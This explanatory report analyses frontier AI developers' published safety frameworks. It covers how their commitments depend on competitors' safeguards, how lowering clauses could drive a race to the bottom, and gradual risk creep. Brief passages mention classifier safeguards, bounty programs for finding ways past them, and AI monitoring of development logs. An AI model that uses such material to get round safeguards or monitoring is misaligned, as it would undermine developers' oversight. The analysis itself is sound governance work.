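# Industry practice as the standard for AI developers' safety commitments

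## What AI developers promise about safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Since 2023 these companies and several others have published promises about what they will do when a model becomes capable of serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. In some promises, the company commits to a level of safety regardless of what anyone else does. Others depend on what competing developers do, so they can become stronger or weaker even if their wording stays the same.

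### What a safety framework contains

Developers set out these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what the developer will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found much the same parts in most of them.

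A framework starts from threats. The most common in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. For each threat, the developer usually sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and promises to test whether its models are getting close. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as blocking dangerous answers or protecting the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Weights need protection because a thief who has them can run the model without the blocks. The framework also states who in the company makes these decisions.

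All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on the use of a model, and eleven address the theft of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight give conditions for halting a model's development. All twelve developers say they intend to update their frameworks.

### One threat, from test to safeguard

Several developers have set a threshold for models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic argues that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do that sort of damage, and that there is no clear reason to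 expect defenses to improve at the same pace.

OpenAI sets nearly the same threshold, but METR's comparison of the wording shows that OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the company cannot argue that its model falls below the threshold because a competitor's newer model already offers the same help.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment to find out whether a model had reached the threshold. It did this once the model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or once six months' worth of later improvements had built up. (Effective compute measures training effort, giving credit for better algorithms as well as more hardware.) Testers had to show that the model fell well short of the threshold. If they could not, the company would treat the model as having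 crossed it.

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it explained that by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. Passing was not strong evidence of high risk either, presumably because a model that does well on questions about pathogens may still be of limited use at a laboratory bench. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they end. The company had switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

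Anthropic calls this set of safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The central part is a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material of concern. The company also offers rewards to outsiders who find a way past the classifiers, makes exemptions for trusted users, and has security meant to keep criminals and other non-state attackers away from the model's weights.

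These blocks also stop biologists with harmless questions, and Anthropic keeps adjusting them. When it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this would sometimes affect harmless requests, but said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Two months later, it cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

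By September 2026, Anthropic no longer had much doubt that the next version of the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, according to its *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanies a release. Anthropic therefore sold the model to the general public with the biology safeguards on, and offered vetted individuals and organizations a version with fewer of them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models Anthropic released in November.

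The uncertainty has moved up to the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons and the rare experts who could design them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's November tests. In an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, but graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what result would have put it over. His complaint is fair, because in practice someone at the company weighs mixed evidence and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, even though the threshold looks automatic on paper.

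### Where the frameworks came from

The first set of promises dates from July 2023, when leading AI companies agreed to the White House's eight *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Among other things, the companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find weaknesses, including ways a model could lower the barriers to biological weapons. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than each company's best at the time, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The commitments did not set capability thresholds or require companies to stop development.

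Anthropic added both in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which built on an idea that METR had introduced. Under the policy, a model that exceeds a certain level of capability requires stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that competition would raise safety standards. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

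Governments then tried to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea secured voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company would choose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting quite different levels of danger.

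Four more companies had joined by December 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks then, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assessed twelve. Six signatories, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, had published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary in the first sentence of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July. "Voluntary" here applies to more than the decision to have a policy.

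The company writes its own safety policy, choosing the threats, thresholds and safeguards, and judges whether it has followed that policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model may go ahead. As checks on them, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

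Outside experts sometimes examine the substance of developers' safety claims. In November 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold. A review like this usefully puts a disagreement on the public record, but it gives METR no say in the company's decisions.

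Finally, the company can change the text. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026. The Board of Directors must approve each change, and the company publishes the new text and a record of the differences by the day the change takes effect. Some changes have loosened the policy. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats in question did not require this. Other changes have tightened the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the Board, has been able to approve the choice of outside reviewers and request a review itself.

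California's Senate Bill 53 has begun to limit this freedom by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. However, the passage on thresholds that METR quotes from the law only requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds. It does not set a level of danger that every company must respect. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

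### Absolute and relative commitments

An absolute commitment is a promise to meet a stated level of safety whatever competitors do. The term doesn't describe how strict the promise is or who could enforce it. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This promise didn't depend on competitors, but it was still loose in other ways, since Anthropic decided what was acceptable and could rewrite the policy, which it later did.

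A relative commitment is a promise whose content or force depends on what competitors do. For example, a developer might promise to keep its safeguards at least as strong as those of its main competitors. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of such commitments.

What a relative commitment requires depends on the industry baseline, the level of safety practice against which the promise is measured. The baseline can be the best practice in the industry, the typical practice or the lowest. If four developers run the same test of dangerous biology questions and their safeguards block 95, 90, 90 and 40 percent of the questions, a company that promises to match the industry might have to block 95, 90 or 40 percent, depending on which baseline it means.

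The floor is the lowest level of safety practice or restriction that any relevant developer maintains, which in this example is 40 percent. If the weakest developer lowers its filter to 20 percent, the floor falls by half, even though the other three have changed nothing. A company that has promised to match the best practice must still block 95 percent, and one that has promised to match typical practice must still block 90. But if the two developers in the middle also drop to 20 percent, so does typical practice, and a promise to match it requires far less, although its wording hasn't changed. An absolute commitment to block 90 percent would still require 90 percent unless the company changed the text.

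## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

In at least six safety frameworks, a developer's commitments depend partly on other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen frameworks in existence as of October 2025 and found such clauses in those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

All six companies reason from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, rather than from its total, or absolute, risk. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, partly because absolute risk is harder to measure. A company can measure marginal risk against several baselines, such as what people can do without AI, the tools of some past year, or its own previous model. A competitor's model is a less common baseline, and using one ties the company's duties to the conduct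 of a firm it doesn't control.

Some clauses let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic's current policy instead requires the company, in some situations, to keep up with competitors whose safeguards are strong. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether their own model is dangerous at all. The wordings given here for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from October 2025 or before, and the companies may have revised them since.

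### Permission to lower safeguards

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, included a narrow exception under which the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency." The policy's example was a situation in which a reckless developer would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governmental authorities.

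In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause, which no longer required an emergency or prior consultation with a government. It kept this clause in the May 2025 revision. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

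This exception qualified the promise of adequate safeguards that opens Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), because a competitor's behavior could change which safeguards Anthropic required of itself.

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens up a route that has no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

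The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in that capability area, so a competitor's weak biology filter wouldn't justify weaker defenses against hacking. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

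These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were at the time, since Anthropic had not promised to stay ahead of the weaker developer. Even so, the last condition may secure very little. In the earlier example, four developers' filters block 95, 90, 90 and 40 percent of dangerous biology questions. If OpenAI were one of the two at 90 percent, and the developer at 40 percent had a model at the High level, OpenAI could cut its filter to 45 percent and still be more protective than that developer. Only its own judgment that overall risk had risen could then stop it. The industry baseline in this clause is thus the weakest practice among developers with models at that level.

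Under the framework, OpenAI also considers competitors when it judges a new model's safeguards. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. Among other factors, the group must weigh the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence about their safeguards. At this step, OpenAI does not have to confirm rigorously that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, announce the comparison separately or stay more protective than the competitor. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which could reveal the comparison. But the group could accept a modest safeguard partly because other companies have worse ones, without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

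The April 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest published version. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. The company was still applying the framework at that time.

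OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties under Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its rule for accepting risk does not mention competitors. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough further safeguards. An adjustment under the marginal-risk clause would therefore still have to stay within those levels, though OpenAI sets them itself.

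Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, had no competitor clause. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether organizations across the field adopted similar ones. Read literally, this meant the company might not adopt any of the protocols if others did not. It removed the line in September 2025 but kept some weaker wording. It still stated that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them, which is an opinion about effectiveness and does not by itself permit anything. In a passage on security, the company went further and reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels if, for example, a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

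That permission makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing weights if an equally capable model is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to allow such comparisons for security when the other model is open, but it is less clear whether the code allows them for other safeguards.

### Danger defined by comparison with other models

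Meta's February 2025 framework has no clause about lowering safeguards, because the comparison with other models is already part of its thresholds, which apply before safeguards are considered. Meta sets these thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

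The effect depends on the order of release. Suppose a competitor releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and Meta then finishes a model with the same ability. If the competitor's model is enough for the attack, Meta's is no longer essential and may fall below the critical threshold. If Meta had finished first, the same model could have been above the threshold. This follows from a literal reading of the definition, but Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

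Microsoft's and Amazon's wordings are milder. Microsoft, also in February 2025, said its overall assessment of a model considers the uplift the model gives beyond currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This comparison is one consideration among several, so it doesn't settle the result as it can at Meta. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, and its example is internet search. Other companies' models might count as existing tools, but Amazon did not say so.

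How much competitors' releases affect a threshold depends on whether its baseline moves. Microsoft compares a model with what is "currently" available, so any developer's strong open-weight release raises the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, like its biology threshold, has a fixed baseline, which for AI research is what the company's own researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic likewise defines its threshold for novel weapons by the help a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release can still affect what OpenAI or Anthropic does after a model crosses one of these fixed thresholds.

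### Anthropic's Appendix A

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep its models' risk at acceptable levels regardless of what others did, and the clause on lowering safeguards that went with it. Its new commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. They cover three situations: Anthropic is ahead, its competitors have strong safeguards, or one competitor has found a better safeguard.

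The first two commitments concern only "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic reserves for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI advances as much in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. A model that can help a novice build a known biological weapon is not highly capable in this sense unless it also meets the research threshold.

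Anthropic's lead clause, its commitment for when it is ahead of competitors, applies if the company has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, and will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. Under those recommendations, a developer of such a model should be able to argue that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It should be able to argue much the same about its own employees, including the chief executive.

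The duty to delay lasts only until Anthropic "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. Delaying shrinks that lead, so Anthropic can end the duty by complying with it. If competitors are six months behind and the safety argument takes nine months to complete, Anthropic may resume without the argument after six months at most, and probably sooner, since a lead of a few weeks is hardly significant.

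The matching clause applies when "all competitors" with a highly capable model, or with one coming soon, can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has strong evidence of this. Anthropic must then meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and must delay development and deployment until it does.

Because the matching clause refers to "all" these competitors, whether it applies depends on the one with the weakest practice. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models. Two have excellent safeguards, but the third cannot make a convincing case for its own. The matching clause doesn't apply, and neither does the lead clause, because Anthropic isn't alone. Anthropic then has no duty under Appendix A to delay anything, even if its safeguards are worse than those of the two careful competitors. The duty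 would come into force if the third company improved its safeguards or left the market. Anthropic would then have to match a standard higher than the weakest practice. That standard is apparently the best practice, since Anthropic must meet or exceed the posture of "these competitors", although the wording would also allow a comparison with what is typical among them.

Even a careful competitor can leave Anthropic free to proceed if it publishes little about its safeguards, because the clause applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that each competitor can make its case. The lead clause also leaves Anthropic free to proceed when it is in doubt, because if it is unsure whether a competitor is close behind, it lacks clear evidence that none is. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.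 The policy also does not specify which firms count as competitors or how long "soon" is.

The last commitment, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", is not limited to highly capable models and so can apply today. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could introduce something similar at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard. It will not necessarily delay development or deployment to do so. The baseline is therefore the best practice in the industry, subject to the limit on cost. In the earlier example, a developer that blocked 90 percent of dangerous questions would have to try to reach 95 percent if the improvement was significant and the better filter cost no more than the competitor's.

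In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and that it will not delay if it tries and fails to match strong competitors. The second objection does not fit version 3.4, because the matching clause requires delay and only the upleveling clause allows the company to proceed after trying and failing. The first is more accurate for highly capable models, since outside the lead clause Anthropic's duty to delay depends on every relevant competitor being careful.

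Anthropic can also change when these commitments apply by revising the research threshold, without editing the appendix. It did so in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is defensible, but the change also narrowed the situations in which the lead and matching clauses apply.

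| Clause | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Permits looser restrictions | A reckless developer threatens imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic consults governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Permits weaker safeguards | A developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Permits weaker safeguards | A developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets its four conditions |
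| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Permits weaker security | Public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Anthropic, lead clause, 2026 | Requires a strong safety case, with delay if needed | Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model |
| Anthropic, matching clause, 2026 | Requires matching, with delay if needed | All competitors with highly capable models can argue that they have contained the risk |
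| Anthropic, upleveling clause, 2026 | Requires an effort to match, not necessarily delay | A competitor has a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match |
| Meta, February 2025 | Defines danger by comparison | The threat would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | Define danger by comparison | The model adds to what available tools can do |

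### What Anthropic promises whatever competitors do

Anthropic separates the plans it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Its firmest plan is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help a novice with a known weapon, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a novel weapon, it will extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use.

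The industry-wide recommendation on novel weapons is stricter. A developer should be able to withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security close to level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND.

The plans and the recommendations differ most on automated research. Version 2.2 required that a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress have, at a minimum, security that would protect its weights from state-level attackers. Version 3.4 moves that standard to the recommendations. Anthropic's own plans are now to complete some ambitious research projects on security, to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and to assess its models' behavior systematically. It also wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programs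 combined. These tasks are substantial and do not depend on what competitors do, but none of them sets a level of security that Anthropic must reach before it trains or releases a model.

Mowshowitz also complains that version 3 contains no gate before deployment, and the text largely supports him. Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy doesn't require the analysis to reach any particular result. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside Appendix A, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

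Anthropic's disclosure duties are firmer. In each Risk Report, it must analyze the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standards. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. Anthropic may therefore go ahead because of a competitor's weakness, but it can't call its own model safe on that basis.

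Anthropic has further duties if it determines that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must describe what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation. The 2024 and 2025 clause already included the acknowledgment and the lobbying, but it did not require the company to publish a comparison with its competitors.

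If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it alone. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause has no equivalent requirement. GovAI described the rule in version 3.0 as applying whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but version 3.4 applies it only when marginal risk plays a major role. The policy leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether a role is major, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two usual approvers. The rule is still a real check, because at least 200 employees see the full report and could object if the company had played down the role of marginal risk.

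Anthropic must get outside review in one case, whatever competitors do. If a Risk Report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller text and comment publicly.

### No known use so far

No company is known to have formally invoked one of these clauses by early December 2026. This is evidence that OpenAI has not made an adjustment under its marginal-risk clause, since it would have had to announce one. It is much weaker evidence about the other clauses. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind's framework do not require the company to announce a change in security. A company that defines danger by comparison never has to invoke a clause. For example, if Meta concluded that its model was not uniquely enabling, the model would fall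 below the critical threshold.

If Anthropic relied substantially on marginal risk, it would have to disclose this in its Risk Reports. In the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed, which covers automated research, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. This claim is about absolute risk and does not depend on a comparison with competitors. Anthropic also wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

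Appendix A may become relevant soon. GovAI called "highly capable" a very high bar when it analyzed version 3.0. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on November 10, in a filing for its planned share offering, that it had met the research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

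The evidence from the summer was already close to the threshold, which is a speedup in progress by a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

The filing does not establish whether the lead clause or the matching clause now applies. The policy uses the label "highly capable" for individual models, and the filing, by Zinner's account, does not identify the future models Anthropic has in mind or give their expected dates. If one of them is imminent, the answer depends on how close competitors are and how good their safeguards are. Anthropic stated in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of the threshold and that more reports would follow. Later that month, Anthropic's chief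 executive, Amodei (2026), announced further safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he presented as voluntary and unilateral first steps toward the legislation he wants.

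## What follows when developers match a weaker competitor

A weak competitor can lead a company to weaken its safeguards even if the company's promise isn't tied to the weakest practice. Suppose a single score from 0 to 100 could describe the strength of each of five developers' safeguards. A has made an absolute commitment to stay at 80. B has promised to match typical practice, meaning the median, or middle score, of the five. C and D stay 10 points above the lowest score. E has the lowest score, 40, and has promised nothing.

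E then cuts its safeguards to 10. C and D fall to 20, which is still 10 points above E. The median is now 20 instead of 50, so B falls to 20 as well.

| Developer | Rule | At the start | E cuts | C and D follow | B follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | Matches the median | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| C | Stays 10 above the lowest | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| D | Stays 10 above the lowest | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
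| E | None | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 270 | 240 | 180 | 150 |

E's cut of 30 points has led to a total fall of 120 points, including its own, and only A hasn't moved. If either C or D had stayed at 50, B would have too, because the median would not have changed. A promise to match typical practice therefore protects against one careless company, but not if enough others follow that company.

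The fall ends at 20 because C and D must stay above E. If they could go below E, each could cite the other's latest cut to justify its own, and their rules would let both fall to 0.

Real companies would not act so mechanically. C and D resemble OpenAI under its marginal-risk clause, but that clause allows a cut without requiring one, and only if OpenAI judges that the cut doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. The fall of 120 happens if every company goes as low as its rule allows.

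### Whether anyone has to climb back

Suppose E returns to 40. If C and D treat their rule as a duty, they go back up to 50, the median rises to 50, and B follows. The industry recovers all 120 points. But most real clauses that let a company lower its safeguards do not clearly require it to raise them again.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its summary of the April 2025 changes, lists the conditions for an adjustment, but none covers what happens when the competitor improves. OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and this condition would have some effect if it continues to apply after the cut. If E's safeguards returned to 40, OpenAI could not stay at 20. It would have to go above 40, but it would not have to return to 50. If E withdrew its model instead of repairing it, OpenAI would have no competitor to stay ahead of, and the condition does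 not specify whether OpenAI would then have to undo the cut.

Anthropic's old clause, in force until February 2026, may have worked similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reported in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Anthropic had promised to keep its safeguards more conservative than the weaker developer's. The clause that Williams and colleagues quote from the May 2025 policy contains no such promise. Neither account mentions restoring safeguards.

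If C and D don't restore their safeguards, E's recovery may not last. At 20, theirs are now the weakest, so if E adopted a clause like OpenAI's, it could cite C and D as competitors with weaker safeguards and cut its own to 21.

Anthropic's current policy includes duties to improve, but a competitor's partial recovery wouldn't trigger them. The upleveling clause would require a developer at 20, whether or not E recovered, to try to match A's safeguards if it could do so at a comparable cost. The matching clause applies only if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for its safety, and if E couldn't do that at 40 before its cut, it can't do it after returning to 40.

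### Sudden falls and slow drift

The example describes a sudden fall after one company defects, which Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. They argue that when companies define marginal risk relative to their competitors, the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry, and others may quickly lower their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They think this could happen unless a government or regulator can step in.

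Safeguards can also weaken gradually. If many companies each take small steps that add a little risk, every step can look reasonable while the total risk grows. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep," and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

Suppose companies treat any increase of less than 1 percent in overall risk as too small to matter. Five companies each make four decisions a year, and each decision raises overall risk by 0.9 percent. After one year, or twenty decisions, risk is about 20 percent higher. After three years it is about 71 percent higher, and no company has broken its own rule.

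The AI researcher David Scott Krueger makes a related complaint in *Marginal risk is BS*. A company whose next step would add too much risk can split it into smaller steps and add the same total risk just as quickly. Risk also accumulates across companies, so ten that each add 1 percent in a month add about 10 percent between them. A limit on how fast a company may add risk would address the splitting of steps, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose one. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry, since otherwise each new company would get its own allowance.

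Drift is easy to miss when the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, compares a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. If the baseline includes existing models, each new model may seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A company that uses a fixed baseline measures the total increase in risk each time.

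The Frontier Model Forum fairly describes the case against fixed baselines. Such baselines could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and without common standards the company may not be able to keep to its baseline for long. Fixed baselines also don't account for changes that have nothing to do with AI. If a laboratory supplier starts selling a kit that makes a dangerous procedure easy, someone using a 2021 baseline might blame the model for help that anyone can now buy.

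Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in the frameworks of six companies, the same six that were the Forum's members in June 2025. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question. It suggested, as one approach, that developers commit to standards as stringent as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this workable. It did not specify whether the baseline meant the best, typical or lowest practice. If it meant the lowest, the commitment would have allowed every cut in the example, because E's cut would have lowered the baseline for everyone else.

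Outsiders would probably notice a sudden fall in safety standards, especially since OpenAI has to announce any adjustment it makes under its clause. A gradual decline is harder to see unless someone tracks the cumulative change. Anthropic does some of this for its own models in its Risk Reports. It must estimate absolute risk, discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, and make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. A series of individually insignificant increases could still pass the comparison with the last report, so the estimate of absolute risk is the better protection, provided the company can make one with any accuracy.

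### What a developer can know about a competitor

A company that lowers its safeguards because of a competitor assumes that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards. If both are true, anyone the company blocks can get the same help from the competitor, so lowering its own safeguards adds little risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used versions of this argument in their frameworks. Williams and colleagues, who examine it step by step in an October 2025 brief for GovAI, found no detailed justification in the other four companies' frameworks. They grant that the argument has intuitive appeal, since a company may reasonably ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. They also suspect a commercial motive that no company states in its framework, because strict safeguards can put a company at a disadvantage.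 But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and may give a company more influence over future regulation.

The company first has to establish how dangerous the competitor's model is, which is difficult even for its own models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI reported only preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It needed two more weeks and additional evaluations to conclude that Astra did. OpenAI could test Astra as much as it liked, which it can't do with a competitor's unreleased model.

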